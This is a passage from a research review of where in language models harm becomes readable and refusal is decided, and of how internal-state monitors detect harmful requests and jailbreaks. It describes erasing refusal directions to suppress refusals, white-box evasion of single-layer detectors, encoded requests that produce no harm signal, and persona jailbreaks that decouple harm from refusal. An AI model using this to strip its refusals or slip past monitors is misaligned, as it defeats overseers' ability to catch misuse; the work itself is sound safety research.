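With standard training, Huginn reached 79% of its full refusal gap after four of 32 loops, or an eighth of its normal computation. The smaller Ouro models needed half of theirs to get about as far. A share of the total depth therefore transfers no better between recurrent models than between ordinary ones. (The number of loops doesn't transfer either, since a loop in Ouro is the whole stack and in Huginn only the middle block.)

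In Huginn, random-loop training kept the rate of harmful help at 4% or less at every depth. But after one loop, the model refused harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, and from four loops on, the gap between the two refusal rates was slightly smaller than with standard training. At shallow depths, random-loop training therefore made the model safer but not much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

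The results for Ouro-1.4B are better. After one loop, the model helped with about 1% of harmful requests under both kinds of training, but it refused 87% of harmless requests with standard training and 59% with random-loop training. The refusal gap was 0.12 with standard training and 0.40 with random-loop training, which kept its advantage in all three repetitions of the training. At full depth, random-loop training left math accuracy unchanged at 78%. The model still needed later loops, since it refused more than half of harmless requests after one, but random-loop training made refusal available earlier. The depth of refusal therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

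### The order carries over, but the layer numbers do not

In all these designs, harm becomes readable before the model can produce a dependable refusal. Weng and colleagues found that this order was typical across their 18 pairs of base and instruct models. *HARC* reports that its separation of harm and refusal directions recurs in five model families.

Some of this order is unavoidable, because a model can't refuse selectively before it has information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the last layer always feeds the choice of word. The main finding is the size of the gap between recognizing harm and settling on refusal, which could in principle have been only a layer or two. Ouro needs at least one more pass through its whole stack, and Sarvam-30B goes through another seven layers after the one where its languages share a harm direction.

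The point where evidence of harm stops mattering varies much more across models. It falls between relative depths of 0.45 and 0.52 in Llama-3.1-8B and perhaps between 0.56 and 0.67 in Sarvam-30B. In Qwen2.5-7B it comes later than 0.52, if it comes at all. These figures come from different methods, so the models could differ more or less than they appear to. The contrast between Llama and OLMo at layer 16 is the most reliable, because the same test gave opposite results in two models with the same number of layers.

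Harm and refusal signals can carry over to a model without attention even when the layers do not. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that passes information between tokens through a running memory instead of attention. They gave both models the same prompts and looked for a rotation that would line up their internal states. A rotation does not change the shape of a space, so it could not have created a harm signal that Falcon-Mamba lacked. A harm probe trained on Llama worked almost as well in Falcon-Mamba as the model's own probe. On a category of harm absent from its training, the transferred probe scored 0.75 and the native one 0.78. The transferred refusal direction also affected Falcon-Mamba's refusals about as much as the model's own direction did.

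Bosco and Srinivasan found that the best place to read the direction differed between architectures. It was the attention output in Llama, the output of the memory block in Falcon-Mamba, and corresponding components in a recurrent model and a hybrid. In each case, what a layer adds gave better results than the accumulated residual stream. This advantage probably depends on the steering strength, because they also found a narrow range of strengths where residual stream directions worked in their models, and many studies of transformers have steered refusal successfully with such directions. Bosco and Srinivasan had to choose the layers and the strength separately for each model, because settings copied from one model failed in another.

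## Whether training changes the depth

Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B have the same number of layers, yet removing evidence of harm at layer 16 lowered OLMo's refusal score but not Llama's. Their developers used different data and training methods, which could explain the difference. Random-loop training made Ouro-1.4B more selective after a single loop, so training can affect depth in at least some designs. In an ordinary chat model, the depth could come from pretraining or from post-training, when the model learns to follow instructions and refuse.

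### What a base model already has

Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their instruct versions and found that probes could detect harm about as well before post-training as after it. Averaged over layers, probes on attention outputs did no better in the instruct models, and probes on MLP outputs did somewhat worse.

An average over layers could hide a change in depth, because it would barely move if harm became readable at layer 3 instead of layer 6. Such a shift is unlikely, since Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers after each layer and got about the same results in base and chat models.

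Base models can also continue a refusal once it has started. When Qi and colleagues began a base model's answers with an apology, the model rarely went on to give harmful help. Pretraining therefore gives a model both information about harm and the ability to write a refusal, but does not reliably link the two.

Reblitz-Richardson looked for an early form of that link in OLMo-3-7B, because Ai2 has released checkpoints from many points in its training. The finished model's refusal direction is the average difference between its states on requests it refuses and requests it answers. The same difference in the base model gives a possible precursor. If post-training had only strengthened something already there, the two directions should be similar.

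The direction found in the base model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the later refusal direction, an angle of about 81°. Random directions matched to the spread of the model's states would exceed a similarity of 0.070 only 5% of the time, so the base model has a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Noise can't explain the low value, since estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. Across 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, the precursor approached its final direction without getting much closer to the later refusal direction, and the similarity between the two stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

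In the same model, by contrast, directions for moral content were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, then rotated them by about 40°, and the later stages left them in place.

Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal directions at a single layer. The result is good evidence that post-training created a mostly new direction, but it can't show whether refusal moved to a different depth.

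In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its released training stages: supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. Erasing a harmful-minus-harmless direction had almost no effect on the base model, which rarely refused even without the erasure. It reduced refusals after supervised fine-tuning, and reduced them more after the later stages.

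After supervised fine-tuning, the direction was already close to its final form at layers throughout the network, and the way its length varied across layers changed little afterward. This suggests that the later training stages did not move it to a different depth. In the finished model, the most effective directions came from layers 7 to 10 of 16, at relative depths of 0.47 to 0.67. But Labunets reports the most effective layers only for the finished model, so they could have shifted between stages.

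### Where post-training adds refusal writing

Post-training changed refusal writing much more than it changed the readability of harm. The MLPs' net harm-selective writing rose in all 18 of Weng and colleagues' pairs of base and instruct models, while attention's rose in 12. The base models' MLPs largely offset one another, writing 7.8 units away from refusal for every 10 toward it, compared with 3.2 in the instruct models. Base MLPs also favored refusal words only 1.1 times as much as unrelated control words, a ratio that rose to 4.2 after post-training.

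The writing also seemed to move toward the output. In the median base model, the last quarter of the network supplied 23% of the positive MLP writing, close to the 25% expected from an even spread. It supplied 64% in the median instruct model and 66% in models trained to reason before answering.

However, Weng and colleagues read the instruct models at the answer boundary of a chat template and the base models at the last token of the input. The end of a request gives a base model little indication that an answer comes next. They therefore repeated the comparison for six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain-text prompt.

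| Model | Net MLP writing, base to instruct | Share from last quarter, base to instruct | Depth of largest contribution, base to instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 to 6.2 | 25% to 23% | 0.74 to 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 to 14.7 | 72% to 79% | 0.85 to 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 to 1.1 | 33% to 22% | 0.87 to 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 to 4.7 | 50% to 43% | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 to 5.6 | 21% to 61% | 0.72 to 0.89 |
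| Gemma 4 12B | -1.7 to 7.8 | 20% to 15% | 0.13 to 0.62 |

Net refusal writing rose in all six pairs, so the increase does not depend on the chat template. The late share rose in two pairs and fell in four. The largest contribution moved later in three models and earlier in two. Some of these shifts mean little, because a base model with almost no net refusal writing has no meaningful depth of refusal.

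The jump from 23% to 64% is therefore weak evidence that post-training moves refusal toward the output in general. The effect of training may be real but limited to one format, if training teaches a model to start refusals at the last template token.

### Training on the first words of a refusal

The strong writing at the answer boundary fits Qi and colleagues' 2024 finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. That finding is about token depth, but the training loss connects it to the layers. A base model will already continue a refusal that has begun, so training mostly has to correct the opening words.

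Labunets works out what that correction does to the model's state. Let $h$ be the state after the last layer, $p_k$ the probability that the model gives to word $k$, and $w_k$ the vector for that word in the unembedding matrix. If the refusal in the training data starts with word $r$, the gradient of the loss on that word is

$$\nabla_h \text{loss} = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r$$

Training moves the state against the gradient, which is toward $w_r$. If almost every refusal in the data starts with "I", almost all of them push the state in that direction. This would help explain why a single direction can control refusal across many topics.

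Real training changes the weights rather than the states, so Labunets also made small weight updates and measured how the states moved. At layer 7, the main axis of this movement had an average similarity of 0.56 to the refusal direction. A loss on the first word therefore affects the middle of the network as well as the end.

Labunets also trained OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words across the refusals from 1 to 16. With more first words, the trained refusals were spread over more directions, mainly in the middle and late layers, and erasing a single direction removed fewer of them. The wording of the training examples therefore affects how concentrated a refusal is, but the experiment did not test whether it also changes the depth at which the model decides to refuse.

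### The same recipe with different seeds

Depth can also vary between models trained in the same way, so any comparison of training methods has to allow for that. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied three base models, each with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers, that had the same pretraining data and differed only in the random seed of the pretraining run. Each base model went through the same post-training four times, with only the order of the examples changed, which gave twelve models.

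Chang and colleagues searched each of twelve models for a refusal direction, using the 2024 method of Arditi and colleagues. Each model had 112 candidates, one for each combination of 16 layers and 7 template positions. No candidate passed the method's filters in all twelve models. The candidate that passed most often, at layer 11 and the second-to-last token of the prompt, passed in five. It also passed most often in 72 models pretrained on 24 other datasets, but in only 14 of the 72.

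In five of the twelve models, no direction passed until Chang and colleagues removed the limit on how much it could change the model's predictions on harmless requests. Four of those five models share a base model, so pretraining seems to affect whether a clean refusal direction exists.

These failures make the models look more different than they are, because a candidate can fail a filter by a tiny margin. The models' best directions came from layer 9 in five cases, layer 10 in four and layer 11 in three, which are relative depths of 0.60 to 0.73. The token position varied much more, with seven models using the first of the seven template positions and the other five using positions from the second to the seventh.

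Some of this agreement on depth may also be a result of the search, which allowed no layer above 11. All twelve choices fell in the last three permitted layers. The same exclusion of late layers limited the 2024 results, but here there is evidence of what it leaves out.

Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs and tested whether the model with the stronger refusal reading on a prompt also refused it more often. A score of 1 would mean that differences in the reading perfectly tracked differences in refusal. Over 72 pairs, the score was 0.31 when the reading was taken at layer 11 and the second-to-last token, but 0.58 at layer 13 and the last token. Layer 13 is at a relative depth of 0.87, beyond the cutoff.

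They then changed the readings at layer 13. On each prompt, they set one model's reading to the value from a model with a different pretraining run, and measured how far its pattern of refusals moved toward the other model's. Let $r$ be the correlation between two models' refusal rates across prompts, and let a twin be a model with the same base and a different post-training seed:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{r_{\text{twin}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

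If the correlation is 0.82 before the change, 0.90 after it and 0.984 between twins, the change closes 0.080 of the 0.164 gap, or 49%. The average over 12 pairings was also 49%. In the three pairings where the same change was tried at layer 11 and the second-to-last token, it closed only 3% of the gap.

The refusal layer of these models is thus 9, 10 or 11 if the term means the layer where the 2024 search finds its best direction, and 13 if it means a layer that tracks which requests a model refuses. Neither is a point where the model commits to refusing or complying. Chang and colleagues applied their change at every token the model wrote, so it could have overturned a decision the model had already made.

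A layer number from one checkpoint should therefore come with the criterion that produced it and a margin of error. In one of the three base models, reordering the post-training examples alone moved the best layer from 9 to 11. That is a shift of 0.13 in relative depth, so a difference of that size between two training methods could be due to chance.

Pretraining has a larger effect on which requests a model refuses. On 3,212 harmful prompts written to get around refusals, refusal rates correlated at 0.98 for two models with the same base and at 0.81 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining data. Both learned an arithmetic task equally well in later reinforcement learning, but one model's refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points and the other's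 by 6. These studies measured refusal rates, not depth, but they show why a comparison of post-training methods needs to start from the same base model.

### Three training methods on the same base models

Nguyen and colleagues made such a comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They used three methods to train each base model to refuse: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning about the request before each decision, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization.

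Nguyen and colleagues then measured the length of the harmful-minus-harmless direction at each layer, relative to the typical length of the model's states there. With ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, this relative length peaked at layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen3-8B, then declined. They call these middle layers, but their relative depths are 0.71 to 0.87 in Llama and 0.63 to 0.86 in Qwen3-8B. With reasoning examples, the relative length rose gradually through both networks without a sharp peak. In Gemma, unlike the other two models, it was greatest in the late layers under ORPO.

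The contrast between a peak and a gradual rise appears in two model families and across many layers, so it is probably more than seed noise and suggests that training can change how the signal is spread over depth. But a harmful-minus-harmless direction reflects the prompt's harmfulness as well as refusal. A model that reasons before answering also needs a less strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually measure such directions.

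Patching showed less contrast between training methods. Copying whole internal states between harmful and harmless runs had its largest effect in the late layers of all three models, regardless of how Nguyen and colleagues had trained them. A state copied from near the output largely determines the next word, so a late peak would be likely under any training method. In Llama, the most influential component was an attention head at layer 30 after ordinary fine-tuning and the MLP at layer 31 after training with reasoning.

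The comparison has other weaknesses. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different training set from the one the other two methods shared. The models also refused at different rates. Gemma refused 36% of the harmless test requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 32% after ORPO and under 1% after training with reasoning. Some differences between layers may therefore reflect how readily a model refuses. Nguyen and colleagues also report only one model for each combination of base model and method, so their results don't directly show how much the findings vary between random seeds.

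### Reasoning moves the decision along the tokens

Training a model to reason before it answers changes the problem more fundamentally, because the model runs through all its layers hundreds of times or more before the visible answer begins. Weng and colleagues tracked how six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models wrote harm and refusal into their internal states during this reasoning. Harm stayed readable throughout, but less so in the middle of the reasoning than at either end, perhaps because the states were then carrying other content.

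Refusal writing, measured as the MLPs' harm-selective writing summed over layers, followed a different course. It stayed low a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the answer boundary. In Qwen3-8B, it was at most 1.7 at those three points and 18.7 at the boundary. With reasoning turned off, the median at the boundary was still 13.9, so the writing does not depend on the model having reasoned.

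*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied outcomes instead of refusal words. The researchers gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, each model wrote five chains of reasoning and five answers from each chain. If the models had always decided before they started reasoning, it would not matter which chain an answer followed. In all four models, the answers varied much less once the reasoning was fixed, and in GPT-OSS-20B the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

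To find where in the reasoning this happened, they selected requests for which different chains led to opposite outcomes. For 32 such requests in each of two models, they cut each chain after successive sentences and had the model continue ten times from each cut.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of a response often determined whether it refused. For one request, one opening sentence led to refusal in all 15 continuations, while another with almost the same meaning led to near-complete compliance, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

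#### How an early decision can coexist with late refusal words

The outcome can depend on the first sentence of the reasoning even though refusal writing appears only at the answer boundary. The writing score is based on words like "sorry", so it can miss a decision that the model has not yet expressed, as in Sarvam-30B. Suppose one opening always leads to refusal and another always to compliance. Halfway through the reasoning, the score could be about 1 in both cases. At the answer boundary, it could then rise to 18 after the first opening and stay low after the second.

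When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that text can hold the decision about whether to refuse until the answer starts. The opening sentence influences the sentences that follow, and attention can draw on all of them at the answer boundary. Asking at which layer the model decides makes sense only for a particular token, because the late layers at the answer boundary may be expressing a decision that an earlier pass through the network put into the text.

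Weng and colleagues' patching experiment supports this explanation. With reasoning off, inserting attention additions from a harmful run at one position made Qwen3-8B refuse 28 more of the 100 harmless requests and Gemma 4 12B refuse 44 more. When the models reasoned first and the harmless run's reasoning was kept unchanged, the same patch raised refusals only from 7 to 9 for Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 9 for Gemma 4 12B. Evidence of harm at that position therefore rarely changed the outcome once the model had written its reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B is less informative because the patch did not increase its refusals in either mode.

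The explanation still needs to be tested in a single model, because Yamaguchi and colleagues ran their sentence-by-sentence analysis on two models outside Weng and colleagues' six. They also chose requests whose outcomes depended on the reasoning, so the first sentence may matter less for clear-cut requests. The difference between the two models may come from how they learned to reason, since GPT-OSS-20B's developers trained it to reason about safety rules. But GPT-OSS-20B is also the larger model, and Yamaguchi and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

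In the chat models that Qi and colleagues studied in 2024, the first few tokens of the answer largely determined whether the model refused. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the reasoning can determine this, so the decision comes earlier in the text but can still depend on a few words.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

No published study seems to locate the layer of commitment at each stage of one model's training. No comparison of depth between training methods seems to include online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it generates during training. Nguyen and colleagues left it out because the training data would then have differed between methods. They also left the combination of preference optimization and reasoning for future work.

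Many of the models needed to test whether training changes the depth are already public. Ai2 has released OLMo-3 checkpoints from before, during and after post-training, and Nguyen and colleagues and Chang and colleagues have released their trained models. Researchers could replace harmful content with harmless content at every layer of each model, as Reblitz-Richardson did in Llama-3.1-8B, and check whether the written answer changes. This would reveal little about base models, which rarely refuse, but it could show whether the layer at which a model commits to refusing changes between supervised fine-tuning and later stages.

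To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers would have to train new models. They could take the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B and post-train each in the same two ways. If the Llama models committed by layer 16 under both kinds of post-training and the OLMo models under neither, the difference would come from the base models. If commitment depended on the kind of post-training instead, developers could choose the depth. Each of the four combinations would need several seeds, because the two-layer shift that Chang and colleagues saw in a 16-layer model would correspond to about four layers in these models.

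For reasoning models, the same test would have to cover the end of the prompt, the end of the first sentence of reasoning and the answer boundary. Qwen3-8B would be a good first model to test, because Weng and colleagues have measured its refusal writing during reasoning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues have shown that its reasoning affects whether it refuses.

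## Where in the network to monitor for harm and refusal

A monitor is a classifier that reads a model's internal state while the model runs and flags requests that should be blocked or reviewed. The layers it should read depend on whether its developers want to detect harmful requests or predict when the model will refuse.

### What early and late readings offer

Reading a layer's hidden state takes almost no computation, so computation is rarely a reason to prefer one layer over another. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) introduces HERALD, a detector that stores one harm direction per layer. For a 32-layer model, these directions take up 262 kilobytes, while a separate classifier with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes.

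Monitoring an early layer saves computation only if the system stops the request there. A monitor at layer 8 of 32 could block a request after a little over a quarter of the computation needed to process the prompt. But most requests are harmless and go through every layer, so the total saving is small.

Reading from an early layer also gains little warning time. If a model takes 200 milliseconds to process a prompt, a reading at layer 8 arrives about 140 milliseconds before one at the last layer, and both arrive before the first word of the answer. The token at which the monitor takes its reading matters much more than the layer, because waiting for part of the answer may delay the warning by seconds.

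The main drawback of monitoring early layers is lower accuracy. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on one benchmark, tested it on that benchmark and seven others, and limited it to different ranges of layers. The table shows the average F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. Layers here are numbered from 1.

| Layers read | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
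|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| 11 to 21 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| 22 to 32 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The early layers did about 4 to 5 points worse than the middle ones, and the middle and late layers were nearly equal. How early a monitor can work also depends on the kind of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm reading first crossed a fixed threshold at layer 9 on average for requests about violence, but at layer 19 for requests about social stereotypes. A monitor at layer 10 would therefore miss many of the requests about stereotypes.

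### Harm in the request or refusal by the model

Most monitors learn from requests labeled harmful or harmless, so they detect harm in the request. A refusal monitor would learn from whether the model refused each request. The two give the same results as long as the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one.

Harm monitors and refusal monitors give different readings in the most important case, when a model is about to help with something harmful. The refusal monitor reads as low as it does for an innocent question, so it can't detect misuse on its own. The harm monitor reads high, but it can't show whether the model will refuse. Harm monitors also work in models that no longer refuse, as Llorente-Saguer's probes did.

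The best layers for monitoring harm may differ from the best layers for monitoring refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, probes predicted refusal best at a relative depth of about 0.8, but harm is readable much earlier. The middle layers also seem to hold harm information that the model uses. When Mohammad and Bayazıt erased their harm direction at a single layer, usually between 14 and 18, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 94.5% to 61%. Erasing it at layer 4 or 30 left the rate at 88% or higher. A probe at layer 30 may therefore separate harmful from harmless requests well, even though the information it reads has little further effect on whether the model refuses.

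Monitoring for harm and monitoring for refusal differ more in reasoning models. HERALD, which reads only the prompt, scored just 1.1 to 1.7 points lower on four benchmarks when Qwen3-8B's reasoning was turned on. But a model's reasoning can determine whether it refuses, so a refusal monitor would have to read the model's state again at the boundary between its reasoning and its answer.

### Whether several layers beat the best one

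Single-layer monitors depend on choosing the right layer. Several groups have built detectors that combine layers, but few have compared them on unfamiliar data with a detector that uses only the best layer.

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, made the most thorough comparison, using nine chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. At each layer, they measured how far the state at the last prompt token lay on the harmful or harmless side of a boundary. They drew this boundary in three ways, using average states, the most similar training examples, or a linear probe. With average states, the reading for a state $h_\ell$ is

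$$m_\ell = \lVert h_\ell - \mu_{\text{harmful}} \rVert - \lVert h_\ell - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert$$

where each $\mu$ is the average state of one group at that layer. The reading is positive when the state lies closer to the harmless average. Each method gives a curve of readings across the layers, which Sim and Park summarized in 13 numbers, including the lowest reading and the share of layers on the harmful side. A simple classifier then combined the 39 numbers.

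When the training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks, the combined detector had an average AUC of 0.955, and the best single layer had 0.941. Sim and Park then tested on each benchmark after leaving it out of training. The average fell to 0.898 for the combined detector and 0.842 for the best single layer, so combining layers helped more on unfamiliar data. But nearly two-thirds of this advantage came from two of the seven benchmarks, and on another it was only 0.009.

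In the Llama models, the advantage on familiar benchmarks shrank with size, from 0.022 at 1B to 0.014 at 8B and 0.006 at 70B. It did not decline steadily with size in the Qwen3 models.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that a monitor is usable. When the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless requests raised false alarms, the combined detector caught 41% of harmful requests and the best single layer caught 34%. On the three hardest benchmarks, they caught 20.6% and 20.0%, so combining layers made almost no difference. If one in 1,000 requests were harmful, then in a million requests the combined detector would catch about 410 of the 1,000 harmful ones at the 41% rate, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. A monitor like this is better suited to choosing requests for a second check than to blocking them.

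#### Whether the shape of the signal matters

Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that how a harm signal develops across layers is itself informative. They compute the cosine similarity between the state and the harm direction at each layer. This reading tends to rise with depth for harmful requests, while it stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. HERALD summarizes the curve in seven numbers, such as the final reading, the first layer above a threshold and the share of steps that go up. For readings of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, that share would be 0.75, because three of the four steps go up.

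On six benchmarks outside its training data, HERALD averaged 88.6 in OLMo2-7B, compared with 87.6 for the best single layer. (The published gap is larger, at 1.8 points, but it compares an average over seven benchmarks with one over eight.) The largest gain, 1.9 points, was on a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute this gain to jailbreaks concealing their intent at first and revealing it gradually. This seems to confuse the order of the words with the order of the layers. HERALD reads the last token of the prompt, and from the first layer on, attention at that token can draw on all the earlier words. Jailbreaks also crossed the harm threshold earlier than any other category, at about layer 7, which is hard to reconcile with intent that emerges late.

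Sim and Park's results suggest the opposite. When they kept only the numbers for which side of the boundary the readings were on and how far from it, the AUC on unfamiliar benchmarks stayed at 0.898. With only the numbers for movement from one layer to the next, it fell to 0.795. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's experiments, by contrast, a classifier that used the raw readings from every layer did no better than one that used the best single layer, and all of the gain came from the seven summary numbers.

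The raw readings may have been at a disadvantage in that test. Mohammad and Bayazıt report 288 weights for both classifiers. With 32 inputs, the raw-reading classifier would have room for only about 8 hidden units, compared with 32 in HERALD. Sim and Park also tested more models, so the gain more likely comes from using several layers than from the shape of the curve.

#### Reading more of the prompt

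Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, tested whether the end of the prompt is the best place to read the model's internal states. They copied states from harmful requests into matching harmless ones, such as from a question about making a bomb into one about making a cake. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, copying the states of three neighboring layers at the token just after the harmful word caused a refusal in more than 60% of pairs at the best depth, compared with about 30% at the last token.

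Monitoring the request's own tokens has another advantage. Text added after the request can't change the states at those tokens, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Hu and colleagues' detector, SALO, reads every prompt token in a band of 11 middle layers and keeps the strongest responses. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts without known jailbreaks and set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark that includes many innocent requests with alarming words. SALO detected at least 85% of each of three kinds of jailbreak in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe detected between 32% and 99%, and SALO did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and jailbreak.

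SALO was not generally better than the probe at telling alarming but innocent requests from harmful ones. Its AUC on XSTest was higher than the probe's in Qwen2.5-7B (0.946 versus 0.930), about equal in Llama and lower in Mistral (0.932 versus 0.970). SALO also reads more tokens and is a much larger network, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of reading several layers. In Llama, a version of SALO that did not combine neighboring layers or tokens did about as well as the full version, except on one kind of jailbreak, where it detected 80% instead of 85%.

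A monitor of internal states can detect only what the model itself represents. Hu and colleagues note that a request in a code the model can't decode may produce no harm signal.

#### A detector that selects its own layers

Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, presented a detector at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 that selects its layers automatically. They trained a small probe at every layer and recorded how its score changed under 16 kinds of rewording. They kept accurate layers whose scores changed in different ways, then trained one small network on the combined states. (Both they and Weng and colleagues call their systems Sentinel, but the two are unrelated.)

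The layers are chosen this way because different layers miss different prompts. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the early layers detected harmful prompts presented as fiction, but the final layers mostly missed them.

Liu, He and colleagues tested a multi-layer detector on seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the six models with detailed results, its average accuracy over four test sets was between 90.5% and 93.7%. They do not compare this with the accuracy of the best single layer on these sets. However, an attacker with full access to the detector evaded a single-layer version every time, but evaded the multi-layer version in at most 58% of cases. Using several layers can therefore make a monitor harder to evade, even if it adds little accuracy on ordinary requests.

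The accuracy figures overstate how well the detector works. In one of the four test sets, about 84% of the prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give the same 84% accuracy that the detector achieved. Its precision and recall in Llama-3.1-8B imply that it flagged about 95% of the harmless prompts in that set. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught 5% to 26% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model.

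The training data may explain this. The harmful examples described explicit images and the harmless ones described pleasant scenes at home, so the detector had little opportunity to learn what separates harmful from harmless text on other subjects.

### Combining a harm score with a refusal score

Weng and colleagues measure the two stages of their account separately. Their system computes a perception score from the harm signal that attention adds and a decision score from the refusal signal that the MLPs write. Both scores are available before the model starts its answer, and the system uses them to determine whether to add a reminder to the request.

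The scores help distinguish two ways in which a model can end up answering a harmful request:

| Perception score | Decision score | Requests that tend to have this profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Harmless requests that the model answers, and some successful jailbreaks |
| Higher | Low | Other successful jailbreaks |
| High | High | Harmful requests that the model refuses, and harmless ones that it wrongly refuses |

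The middle row is the most useful because it takes both scores to identify these jailbreaks, which the model detects as harmful but is not about to refuse. A perception score alone would group them with harmful requests that the model is about to refuse, and a decision score alone would group them with innocent questions.

The other two rows are harder to act on. A jailbreak that leaves both scores low looks like an ordinary request. A harmless request that the model wrongly refuses can look much like a harmful one it rightly refuses, because the model's state contains signs of harm in both cases. The exact scores may still separate some of these requests.

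Weng and colleagues tested the system on eight models and counted both successful jailbreaks and wrongful refusals as errors. If only jailbreaks counted, a reminder that made a model refuse everything would have no errors. Using both scores gave a lower overall error rate than using either one alone, and also did better than the fixed reminders they tried.

The decision score is based on the refusal writing score, so it too could miss a refusal that opens with a neutral sentence or comes only after some reasoning.

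### Copying a layer from a small model to a large one

Suppose a developer has a working monitor at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B and wants one for Qwen2.5-72B. The developer can't reuse the probe, because a state is a list of 3,584 numbers in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger one. The developer has to train a new probe but might place it at the same relative depth. Layer 14 is at a relative depth of 0.52, which corresponds to layer 41 of the larger model's 80 layers.

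A monitor meant to detect harm will probably work reasonably well if it always reads the last layer. Sim and Park found that doing this, instead of choosing the best layer for each model, lowered the average AUC on familiar benchmarks only from 0.941 to 0.933. Harm seems to be readable over such a wide range of layers that a poor choice of layer reduces performance only slightly, although the drop could be larger on unfamiliar requests.

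A monitor meant to predict refusal could fail if the developer copies its layer from another model. In Qwen2.5-72B, steering toward refusal had no effect at layer 40 but worked at layer 60, so layer 41 may not yet contain a usable refusal signal. A new probe at layer 41 could still score well by detecting harm instead, so the developer might not notice the failure.

In a hypothetical test of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, a model refuses 480 of the harmful ones and answers the other 20, along with all the harmless ones. A probe that detects only harm would predict a refusal for every harmful request and be 98% accurate. But it would be wrong about all 20 harmful requests that the model answered, which are the ones the developer most needs to find.

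The alarm threshold also needs to be set again, because raw readings depend on the length of the state vectors, which varies between layers and models. Even within a single model, Mohammad and Bayazıt gained about 2 points of F1 by scaling the states and directions to the same length.

Layer choices are no easier to copy between models when a detector reads several layers. Hu and colleagues chose layers 10 to 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, which correspond by relative depth to about layers 11 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B, but they chose layers 5 to 15 for Llama. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers, yet the method used by Liu, He and colleagues selected seven layers in one and eight in the other, with only two in common. Some of this variation may not matter much, since replacing the selected layers with a second-best group lowered accuracy only from 93.2% to 90.3%.

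Developers have little reason to reuse the layer chosen for a smaller model when testing the larger one directly takes so little time. Liu, He and colleagues needed about 19 minutes to collect Qwen2.5-72B's internal states and train their detector. A developer could train a probe at every layer and compare the probes on a set of requests that includes harmful ones the model answers and harmless ones it refuses.

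## Where in the network to intervene

Developers intervene to make a model refuse more harmful requests, fewer harmless ones, or both. A monitor only needs a layer from which it can detect harm or refusal. An intervention also needs later layers that respond to the change, so the best layer for monitoring may be a poor one to edit.

### Coupling harm and refusal in the late layers

*HARC* (July 2026) treats the separation of the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B's late layers as a weakness, because it lets a prompt raise the harm signal without raising the refusal signal. Successful jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona show this pattern.

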